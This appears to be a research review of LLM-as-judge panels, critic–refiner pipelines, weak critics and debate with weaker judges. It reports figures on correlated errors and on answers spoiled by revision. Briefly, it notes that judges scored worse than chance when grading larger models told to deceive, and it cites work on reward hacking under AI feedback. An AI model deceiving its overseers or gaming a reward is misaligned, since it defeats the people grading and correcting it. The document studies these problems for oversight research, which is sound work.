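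In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that the correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers by one model, 0.52 for different models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the reduction came from switching to a different model, even within the same family.

The paper includes a formula for how often every model in a panel is wrong. With *M* models of accuracy *a* and error correlation *ρ*, it is the product of

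((1 − *a*)*k* + *j*) / (*k* + *j*), where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1

for *j* from 0 to *M* − 1. For four models that each get 80% of questions right, this gives:

| Panel of four | Error correlation | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.16% |
| Different families | 0.47 | 6.4% |
| Same family | 0.52 | 7.5% |
| One model, four attempts | 0.68 | 11.2% |

Even the panel from different families would fail together forty times as often as independent models.

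When models all get a question wrong, the error is hardest to detect if they also give the same answer. Liu measured how often this happened with four models from four developers, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0 of 60 AIME problems, 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 3.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

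The paper describes the floor as near zero in mathematics, but it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, higher than on GPQA. The answer format also matters, because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so wrong answers match more often than in open-ended mathematics. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

The members of this "jury" solve each problem themselves and never judge one another's work. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Using the jury's majority answer to choose among them selected a right solution for 56.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote over the twelve solutions and 30.0% for Qwen3-235B's own scores. This is a good reason not to rely on a model's scores for its own work. It isn't evidence that models from other families are better judges, because the jury contributed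 new solutions by three other strong models.

A larger and more varied panel of actual judges did no better at escaping shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

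9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and those people disagreed on many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

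A model's family matters in some tests. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the correlation in accuracy between models that answer questions about images was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, the difference between same-family and cross-family judges varied from one dataset to another. Training the same Qwen2.5-7B model twice from different random starting points produced two judges with an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

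Model family can be a poor guide to which models make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Replacing a single judge with a system of several models raised the score by 10.0 points in the setup where the system's errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by 3.0 points where they overlapped most. The setup with the largest gain used only Qwen models. The 27-billion-parameter model proposed verdicts and a 9-billion-parameter one checked them.

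## Changing the size of the generator, the critic and the refiner one at a time

The models in the previous two sections mostly gave verdicts, but in many systems a generator writes an answer, a critic comments on it and a refiner rewrites it. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested how the size of each model affects the score in such a system. The sizes of the generator and the refiner mattered a lot, and the size of the critic mattered much less. This seems to conflict with earlier evidence that small models need a strong verifier to correct their answers. The likely explanation is that the critic in this system only comments and never has to decide whether an answer needs changing.

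### The experiment

The refiner receives the task, the first answer and the critic's comments, and revises every answer once, whether or not the answer was right.

To measure the effect of model size in each role, the researchers changed the size of the model in that role and kept the other two at the largest size. When they tested the critic, for example, the generator and refiner were both Qwen3-32B, while the critic had 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 or 32 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment with four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and with Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-8B in the fixed roles.

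There were five tasks, with 320 logic puzzles and 500 problems of each other kind:

- **Meeting planning:** schedule meetings around people's availability and travel times. A plan that breaks any constraint scores zero. The problems come from *NATURAL PLAN* (2024), which uses driving times from Google Maps.
- **News summaries:** cover the main points of an article. The score is the share of reference points covered.
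- **Logic puzzles:** work out from clues who lives in which house and what each person owns. The score is the share of cells filled in correctly.
- **Program optimisation:** make a program faster. The score is the share of programs that are faster and still work.
- **Story completion:** write a missing sentence using given keywords. GPT-4 rates how well it fits.

The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest scores as the size of each model changed. The figures are percentage points, except for story completion, where they are points on GPT-4's rating scale.

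| Task | Qwen3 generator | Qwen3 critic | Qwen3 refiner | Gemma generator | Gemma critic | Gemma refiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Program optimisation | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Story completion | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

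The critic had the smallest range on every task in both families. With Qwen3, the refiner always had the largest. With Gemma, the generator had the largest on three of the five tasks, so whether the generator or the refiner has the larger range depends on the family and the task.

Part of the refiner's large effect comes from the experiment's design, which scores only the text the refiner writes. The critic's comments affect the score only if the refiner acts on them, and a refiner that can't write a working program will fail even with perfect comments.

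Chance also contributes to these ranges. If six pipelines were equally good and each solved about half of 500 problems, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by almost 6 points. The pipelines probably tend to fail on the same problems, which would make the difference smaller. The critic's 4-point range on program optimisation could therefore be mostly noise, but the refiner's 50 points and the generator's 28 are too large for that.

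Critic size still had a noticeable effect on some tasks. On news summaries with Qwen3, changing it moved the score by 8 points, almost as much as changing generator size did. If the answer, the critique and the revision are about equally long, replacing a 32B critic with a 0.6B one saves at most about a third of the computation, which may not be worth a loss of several points.

### A small critic compared with none

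Yang and colleagues also removed the critic and had the refiner revise each answer without comments. They compared this baseline with the pipeline that used Qwen3-0.6B as the critic. The table gives the average gain from adding the critic, first over the six generator sizes and then over the six refiner sizes.

| Task | Gain, averaged over generator sizes | Gain, averaged over refiner sizes |
|---|---|---|
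| Meeting planning | +9.7 | +10.3 |
| News summaries | +4.6 | +5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | +8.0 | +7.9 |
| Program optimisation | +9.0 | +11.1 |
| Story completion | +3.7 | +4.0 |

On every task except news summaries, adding the smallest critic changed the score by more than varying the critic's size did.

The researchers conclude that the comments themselves help, not just the extra step of revising. But their baseline is a revision without comments, not the first answer. If the refiner spoils many good answers without comments, part of the gain may come from limiting that damage. The comments could also help just by signalling that something needs fixing, even if they are wrong about what.

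Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, ran controls that separate these effects. They had Qwen3-8B revise its own answers to 1,000 writing tasks and varied only the feedback. The first answers averaged 72.3 points.

| Feedback | Improvement after revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
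| Comments written for a different answer | +0.55 |
| Comments by gpt-oss-120b | +1.49 |
| Comments by an 8B critic trained to help this refiner | +2.78 |

The trained critic's comments helped only when the refiner received them with the answer they were written about, so their content mattered. But comments from gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training as a critic, raised the refiner's score only about half a point above what it achieved without feedback. By comparison, gains of 4 to 11 points from an untrained 0.6B critic look surprisingly large, although the tasks are very different. Running the same controls on meeting planning and logic puzzles would show how much of those gains comes from accurate comments.

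### What a larger critic adds

Yang and colleagues rated samples of the 0.6B and 32B critics' comments. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's comments and 70% of the large critic's were not misleading. The large critic's main advantage was finding more of the errors.

In one meeting-planning problem, the user starts in the Castro district of San Francisco at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The generator scheduled Ronald from 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy from 10:50 to 11:20.

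This plan has two errors. Ronald gets only 60 minutes, and Nancy's meeting starts 25 minutes before she is available. The 0.6B critic identified only the first error, while the 32B critic identified both.

If the refiner fixes only the error that the small critic identified, Ronald's meeting ends at 10:45. After the same 20-minute journey, Nancy's meeting would start at 11:05, still ten minutes before she is available, and the plan would score zero. A refiner that also checks Nancy's availability would wait until 11:15 and produce a valid plan. A capable refiner can therefore fix errors that the critic missed, which helps explain why the critic's size mattered less.

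A larger critic's feedback can also be too difficult for the refiner to follow. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the refiner, Qwen3-8B, revised a martial-arts story. An 8B critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a rival, and the refiner made most of them. A 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending, and the refiner adopted only isolated parts. A judge model rated the 32B critic's comments higher (9.0 out of 10, against 8.3 for the 8B critic's) but rated the refiner lower for following them (3.5, against 8.75). The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

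The averages over the 1,000 writing tasks support the finding that refiner size matters more, but larger critics also helped somewhat. On a ten-point scale, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B one increased the improvement by 0.09 points when the refiner was Qwen3-8B. Replacing the 8B refiner with a 32B one increased it by 0.31 points. For Llama models, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 0.15 points for the critic and 0.32 for the refiner. The critic's size thus had about 30% as much effect as the refiner's for Qwen3 and about 45% as much for Llama. This test did not include critics as small as 0.6B.

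### How small refiners spoil good answers

With Qwen3-32B as generator and critic, Yang and colleagues tested six refiner sizes on five tasks. In 12 of these 30 pipelines, the final answers scored lower than the generator's first answers. The 0.6B refiner lowered the score on all five tasks, while the 14B and 32B refiners never did.

To find out why, the researchers inspected 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner had made an answer worse. In 41 of them, the critic's comments were not misleading. The refiner tried to follow them but also changed parts of the answer that had been right. In the other nine, the comments were misleading and the refiner followed them.

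A puzzle from the researchers' prompts shows how a good comment can lead to a worse answer. Eric and Arnold live next door to each other, one in a colonial house and the other in a Victorian house. One has an iPhone and the other has a Samsung. Eric lives to the left of the iPhone user, and the Samsung user lives in the Victorian house. The first answer puts Eric on the left in the colonial house with the Samsung, and Arnold on the right in the Victorian house with the iPhone.

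Four of the six cells are right, and swapping the two house styles would fix the other two. The comment is right that the Samsung user must live in the Victorian house. But a refiner could also satisfy that clue by swapping the phones. Eric would then have the iPhone, which breaks the other clue, and only two cells would be right.

The researchers selected 50 cases in which the small refiner had done worse than the 32B refiner with the same first answer and comments. The 32B refiner usually kept the correct parts of the first answer, and it ignored the misleading comments. Because the cases were selected this way, they can't show how often a large refiner makes the same mistakes as the small one.

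### Limits on the finding about critics

The researchers limited each text to 700 tokens, which leaves little room for a critic to work through a problem before commenting. *ARBOR* (2026) allowed Qwen3 up to 8,192 tokens on the same kind of logic puzzle, with its reasoning mode on. A tight limit can hide a model's ability. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* by Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), Qwen3-4B solved 59.0% of the problems in MATH500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 76.0% with 8,192. Larger critics might benefit more than small ones from more room to reason, but this experiment could not show it.

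The problems were also relatively easy. Meeting plans involved at most five people and puzzles had at most ten cells, because even the largest model struggled with harder ones. In the fifteen-model grid, how much a verifier's ability helped depended on the difficulty of the problem, so critic size could matter more on problems outside this range.

The prompts may have made critics of different sizes behave more alike. Each printed critic prompt includes a worked example of a comment that finds fault with an answer, and none shows a critic approving a good one. The example for program optimisation is also mistaken. Its comment is supposed to be about the improved program, which counts everything once, but it objects to rescanning the whole list for every item, which only the original program does. If critics of every size copied this example, they would all tend to criticise the original program,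 which could partly explain why critic size had so little effect on this task.

Finally, the scores don't give correction or corruption rates. Suppose that half of the first answers are right. With a small critic, the refiner corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. With a large critic, it corrects 40% and spoils 30%. Accuracy rises by 5 points in both cases, so the critic's size appears not to matter, even though it changes both rates. Plans and programs either pass or fail, so the researchers could have calculated both rates for those two tasks.

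### When a verifier decides what to revise

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning* by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), a verifier first decides whether an answer needs revision. If it accepts the answer, the answer stays as it is. If it rejects the answer, a refiner writes its own critique and a new solution. (These researchers are not the team behind *MatSciBench*.)

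One test varied only the verifier and kept the same refiner, based on Llama 2 13B. Initially, 42.7% of the GSM8K answers were right.

| Verifier | Verdicts (F1) | Accuracy after revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained to verify | 47.3 | 42.8% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.7 | 31.5% | −11.2 |
| GPT-3.5, ten verdicts combined | 63.6 | 38.1% | −4.6 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 46.3% | +3.6 |
| True answers | 100 | 51.4% | +8.7 |

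Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the final accuracy by almost 15 points, even though the refiner was the same.

With the true answers as the verifier, the refiner corrected 15% of the wrong solutions, which added 8.7 points. The refiner ran at temperature zero, so it should have revised a given solution the same way whichever verifier rejected it. With GPT-3.5 as the verifier, corrections can therefore have added at most 8.7 points. Since accuracy still fell by 11.2 points, the system must have changed between 26% and 47% of the right answers to wrong ones.

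Llama's own verifier did no such damage, even though its F1 score was lower than GPT-3.5's. The researchers had set its confidence threshold for rejecting an answer to maximize accuracy on a separate set of questions. In their main GSM8K experiment, it rejected only 19% of the answers, although 63% were wrong. A weak verifier tuned this way is fairly safe, but it helps little because it accepts most wrong answers.

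The same verifier was more useful for choosing among several solutions. When Llama wrote ten solutions per problem and the final answer was chosen by a vote weighted by the verifier's confidence, accuracy rose from 37.2% to 44.3%. Revising a single solution based on GPT-4's verdicts raised it only to 41.4%.

### Why the refiner changes how good the verifier must be

The formula for the change in accuracy can be extended to include the verifier's decision. Suppose the verifier rejects a share *r* of the wrong answers and a share *s* of the right ones. Of the answers it receives, the refiner corrects a share *k* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. If *p* is the starting accuracy, then

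change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*rk* − *psd*

Revision therefore raises accuracy only if

*r*/*s* > *pd* / ((1 − *p*)*k*)

The left side measures how well the verifier tells wrong answers from right ones. The right side is the minimum that the refiner requires. Here are two examples with the 42.7% starting accuracy from the Llama experiment:

| Refiner | Wrong answers corrected (*k*) | Right answers spoiled (*d*) | *r*/*s* needed |
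|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Strong | 60% | 5% | 0.06 |

With the weak refiner, the verifier has to reject wrong answers at three times the rate it rejects right ones. The strong refiner improves accuracy even if it revises every answer (*r*/*s* = 1). The correction rate in the first row matches Llama's, and the other rates are illustrative.

This can reconcile the two experiments. Yang and colleagues always revised, but their largest refiners mostly left good content unchanged, so the refiner was in effect also deciding what to change. Zhang and colleagues trained their refiner only on wrong solutions, so it learned to look for an error in everything it received and needed a verifier to filter out right answers first.

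### Deciding does not always need a large model

Some decisions about revision are easy enough for a small model or a simple formula. Dip and colleagues trained small models to decide when Qwen3-4B should recheck its solution. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.5% when Qwen3-4B always rechecked, 76.3% when a 1.7B model decided, 75.7% when a 0.6B model decided, and 75.9% with a simple formula based on signs such as the solution's length and whether it was finished.

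The formula did so well because many of the failures were solutions that had reached the length limit, which a program can detect without understanding mathematics. On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 solutions were cut off, and checking them raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Checking the finished solutions lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A wrong solution that looks complete is much harder to recognise. Giving Qwen3-4B a longer limit from the start worked about as well as any of these methods and used fewer tokens overall.

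A model's first answer can contain other signs of whether to revise it. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on three sets of questions. Always revising lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. Zhang also trained simple classifiers to decide when to revise, based on signs such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to yes-or-no questions about a text were 80.8% accurate. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when the model always revised, but rose to 86.0% when the classifier decided.

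The classifiers could also block useful revisions. On questions about cause and effect, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. These results are provisional because some classifiers may have been tested on questions that were also used to develop them.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. The weak verifier's performance in the 2024 experiment therefore reflects that model and its training, and doesn't show the best that a model of its size can do.

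### Commenting and deciding as different abilities

A critic's comment can be useful if it identifies just one real error, but a verifier should accept an answer only if the answer has no errors. Suppose a model detects each error 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will find at least one error in 94% of answers that contain three, giving the refiner something to fix, but it will accept 40% of answers that contain only one. A model that misses many errors can therefore still help improve poor drafts, but would be unreliable at verifying nearly correct ones.

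A good refiner can make up for a critic's mistakes by adding what a comment misses or ignoring a comment that is wrong, as the 32B refiner did. But it never sees a wrong answer that a verifier has accepted. A verifier also has to recognise right answers, while a critic that always looks for faults does not.

Experiments on training critics suggest that the ability to write helpful comments can develop separately from the ability to judge answers. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-3B and rewarded it according to whether the revised answer was right. Its comments became more helpful, but its verdicts remained poor. With each of three versions of this reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. Two versions produced critics that discouraged changes, so few right answers were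 lost but few wrong ones were corrected. The third, which gave extra reward for corrections, produced a critic that encouraged changes, even to right answers.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar division in a system that writes websites. Training the system's critic in stages, both to judge pages correctly and to write comments that led to better ones, worked better than training it for either alone. Training it only to judge gave better results than training it only to comment on one benchmark, and worse results on the other.

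## Weaker models correcting stronger ones

A weaker model can help a stronger one. In the experiments on model roles, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the work of a much larger refiner. But a weaker model can also make a stronger one much less accurate. In an arithmetic test by Reitich, one model's accuracy fell by 16 points after it read a weaker model's solutions.

### Reading another model's solution

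Reitich generated 500 arithmetic problems and gave them to Llama 3.2 and a Mistral model. Each model solved them alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in view. The paper doesn't give the models' sizes, so "weaker" here means only that Mistral was much less accurate on these problems.

| Model answering | Solution shown | Right alone | Right after reading | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
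|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) |
| Mistral | Llama's | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |

Llama started with 81 wrong answers and spoiled more than 81 correct ones, so it would have lost accuracy even if it had corrected every original error. It lost accuracy because it started with so many correct answers. By the accounting identity, a model that corrected wrong answers and spoiled correct ones at the same rates, but started at Mistral's 34.6%, would have gained about 16 points.

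Each model was instructed only to solve the problem, not to criticise or check the solution it was shown. The rates therefore measure how another model's work influences a new attempt, and are weak evidence of the ability to find errors. Mistral could have made most of its gain by copying. If it had copied every answer from Llama, it would have scored 83.8%, only seven correct answers fewer than its actual result.

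Llama did not just copy Mistral's solutions, or its accuracy would have fallen to 34.6%. If Mistral's worked solutions were as accurate as Mistral's own answers, at least 246 of Llama's 419 right answers were paired with a wrong solution. Llama kept more than half of these answers, but it changed enough of them to lose far more right answers than it gained.

The loss occurred on more than one set of problems. Across three sets, reading Mistral's solutions lowered Llama's average accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%. The rates from any two sets predicted a loss at every level of difficulty in the third, so a developer who had measured these rates in advance would have known to leave out Mistral's solutions.

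The programming test mentioned earlier shows similar damage when a model revises its own work. Llama broke 28 of 357 working programs without a text by Mistral and 100 with it. Of the 357 programs, 83 failed only with Mistral's text and 11 only without it.

The test left out the 603 of Llama's 960 programs that had failed at the start, so it can't show whether Mistral's text also helped Llama fix some of them. The text would have had to lead to 72 more repairs, or 12% of the failed programs, to offset the extra damage. The test also didn't compare Mistral's text with an irrelevant one, so some of the damage may come from having more to read rather than from Mistral's mistakes.

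### Commenting on a stronger model's answer

A weaker model might do less harm if it only comments on an answer, because it doesn't give the stronger model a complete wrong solution to copy. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Qwen3-8B attempted each problem, Qwen3-1.7B commented on the solution, and Qwen3-8B then revised it. Both models used their reasoning mode.

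The critic had no special training for this task. Its prompt contained the problem and the larger model's answer, but not the correct answer. The paper doesn't give the wording of the instruction.

The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.67% (43 of 60 problems) to 75.00% (45), although the critic could solve only 40.00% (24) by itself.

A gain of two problems is weak evidence, because two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much. When Qwen3-8B answered all the problems a second time without any comments, it solved six of the 17 it had missed, so its answers evidently vary a lot between attempts.

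Jin and colleagues also tested Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, with comments from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini on GPQA, a set of science questions, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. For every test, they counted how many problems had at least one right answer among several attempts. The stronger model writes two texts for each revised answer, so a fair comparison is between 8 revised answers and 16 fresh ones.

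| Test | One fresh answer | One revised answer | Any of 16 fresh answers | Any of 8 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| GPQA | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |

By this comparison, comments on AIME answers were no better than extra attempts. The GPQA result depends on the number of attempts, since 4 revised answers reached 77.3% and 8 fresh ones reached 81.3%. On IFEval, the revised answers were clearly better, even though there were half as many to choose from.

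The IFEval result is the paper's best evidence that comments from a smaller model can help. However, the researchers did not test whether Phi-4 would have gained as much by revising without comments or with its own. They also do not report how well Phi-4-mini follows instructions by itself, so it may not be the weaker model on that test.

The content of the comments affected the results. The researchers reused comments that had once led Phi-4 from a right GPQA answer to a wrong one, applying them to other answers to the same question. With four attempts, 68.2% of the questions then had a right answer, compared with 74.7% without comments. Comments that had once led from a wrong answer to a right one raised the share to 80.3%, though such comments may reveal the answer.

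In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so that the larger model would answer as if it had already read them. Its average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept only comments that had led to a correct answer, so it still required knowing the correct answers.

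### A weak judge with a strong critic

A weaker model can also judge a stronger model's answers. Developers are interested in this because they want to train models on tasks that are hard to grade, but a judge that accepts wrong answers rewards the model for its mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a strong critic makes a weaker judge more reliable.

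A strong model answers a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. A second copy of the model agrees or disagrees with the answer and explains why. The two copies then exchange arguments, and a weaker model reads everything and accepts or rejects the answer. In the baseline, the first copy defends its answer without a second copy to assess it.

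The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for accepting right answers and another for rejecting wrong ones. They report wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers, which the table converts to false acceptance rates. The first two pairings worked on ARC-AGI-2 and the others on programming.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic (points) | False acceptance without critic | False acceptance with critic | Critic's own false acceptance |
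|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 38% | 43% | 37% |

The three large gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In these pairings, judges rejected at most about 5% of right answers, with or without the critic.

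When Claude Opus 4.5 judged from the answer alone, it accepted about 40% of the wrong answers and rejected 35% of the right ones. The critic's opening statement improved on this baseline mostly because it led the judge to accept more right answers.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings that gained and those that did not. The first is whether the critic judged answers better than the judge did alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. gpt-oss-120b even accepted more wrong answers than its smaller judge did, so it could do little to improve the judge's decisions. All five strong models were better at judging answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone did not predict a gain.

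The second difference is whether the judge checked what the critic wrote. Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and recorded, for correct verdicts, whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings that gained, judges with a critic did some checking in at least 91% of these cases. gpt-oss-20b checked in 82% of cases without a critic but only 31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's share fell from 67% to 53%.

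One programming problem shows how a critic's comment can help. The task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The generator's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was less than *n*. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B traced the program on the problem's examples, found that it worked on them and accepted it.

The critic objected that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The judge derived this limit itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum is then 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the request is impossible, but the program would accept it. The judge had missed this error when working alone, but it could check the error once the critic had pointed it out, and it then rejected the program.

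gpt-oss-20b failed on an easier check. The critic objected that a program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, where the right answer is 1. The program actually prints 4. The judge wrote a table claiming that the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. No such rule exists, but the judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The experiment can't show which of the two differences matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. The judges in those two pairings may also have lacked the general ability to follow the arguments.

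How much a critic helps also depends on the judge's prompt. Qwen3.5-35B was originally prompted to be sceptical and look for a failing example, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, it judged better without a critic, and the critic's benefit fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the benefit was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one. Scores with a critic barely changed across these tests, so the benefit shrank because the judges scored higher without one.

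In the pairings that improved, the judge scored within about three points of the critic. The judge was thus mostly adopting the critic's verdict, and someone who trusted the critic could have used that verdict directly. The weak judge adds little accuracy, but its checks offer some protection if the critic is unreliable.

The exchange of arguments after the critic's opening statement made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without it in 94% to 99% of cases. Further exchanges may be more useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used another model's verdicts as the reward and found that an extra reply helped more when the judge was weaker.

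### When the receiver can't check the argument

The critics in these tests could choose which side to take, but in many debate experiments one side has to defend a wrong answer, so the judge always hears at least one misleading argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing claims about little-known technologies. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall is not quite statistically significant, but most of the other model judges gained little or nothing. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6%.

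Weaker models seem especially likely to follow a wrong argument. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer that the rest of its group shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%.

Stronger models can also be misled, as Llama's results in the arithmetic test showed. In *SLMJury* (2026), Qwen3-4B judged 87.8% of answers correctly alone, but the best group in which it debated its verdicts with two weaker models reached 84.5%. When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated after initially disagreeing, a copy with the right verdict gave it up in 35% to 40% of cases. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn and Satija, 2025) found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

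These experiments used models that were wrong by accident or had been assigned a side. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) found that judges did worse than random guessing when they scored models 5 to 20 times their size that had been told to deceive.

### What makes a weak critic useful

Suppose a strong model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, and a weak critic objects to a random half of them all, right and wrong alike. The strong model then reconsiders only the answers the critic objected to. The table shows the expected results for two strong models, one that usually rejects mistaken objections and one that changes its answers more often. The last row shows the second model with a better critic, which objects to half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones.

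| Critic | Wrong answers corrected after an objection | Right answers spoiled after an objection | Corrected | Spoiled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Random | 30% | 5% | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Better | 30% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.45 | +1.05 |

In the first row, accuracy rises even though the critic cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A poor critic is therefore fairly unlikely to lower the accuracy of a strong model that can check objections. But this gain comes entirely from the strong model reconsidering its answers, and asking it to reconsider a random half of them would produce the same gain. The critic's comments themselves help only if the critic catches errors that the strong model misses.

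A weaker model can meet this condition because noticing one broken requirement is often easier than producing a complete answer. A critic that can't solve a problem may still see that a text is too long or that a program fails on an empty list, and the stronger model can quickly confirm the error. That would explain why comments helped far more on IFEval than on AIME, where finding a mistake often means solving much of the problem again. The tests in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* do not directly confirm this explanation.

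Even a comment about a real error can do harm if it leads the revising model to change too much. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, had seven models with 7 to about 27 billion parameters translate sentences, comment on one another's translations and revise their own. After one revision, the average score on an automatic quality measure fell from 83.46 to 82.13. Good translations were especially prone to over-editing, while weak ones had more room to improve.

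The researchers then rewrote the comments in a short and a detailed version, each with the same score, main criticism and recommendation. Revisions based on the short version averaged 83.30, and those based on the detailed version averaged 80.67. The short version did better for all seven translators in all six language directions. Revisions based on it were still no better than the original translations, but they lowered quality less than those based on the detailed version.

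Training can also make a small model a better critic than a much larger one. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, rewarded critics when their comments led to revisions that another model preferred to the first answers. To test the critics, they had models of 7 to 70 billion parameters revise answers using the comments, and GPT-4 compared each revision with the original. Revisions based on comments from a trained Llama 2 7B scored 81.1, where 50 would mean no preference. Comments from the same model before training scored 70.8, and those from an untrained Llama 2 70B scored 72.4. These scores are averages over all the revising models, so they don't show how much the small critic helped the largest ones.

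## Models trained to correct themselves

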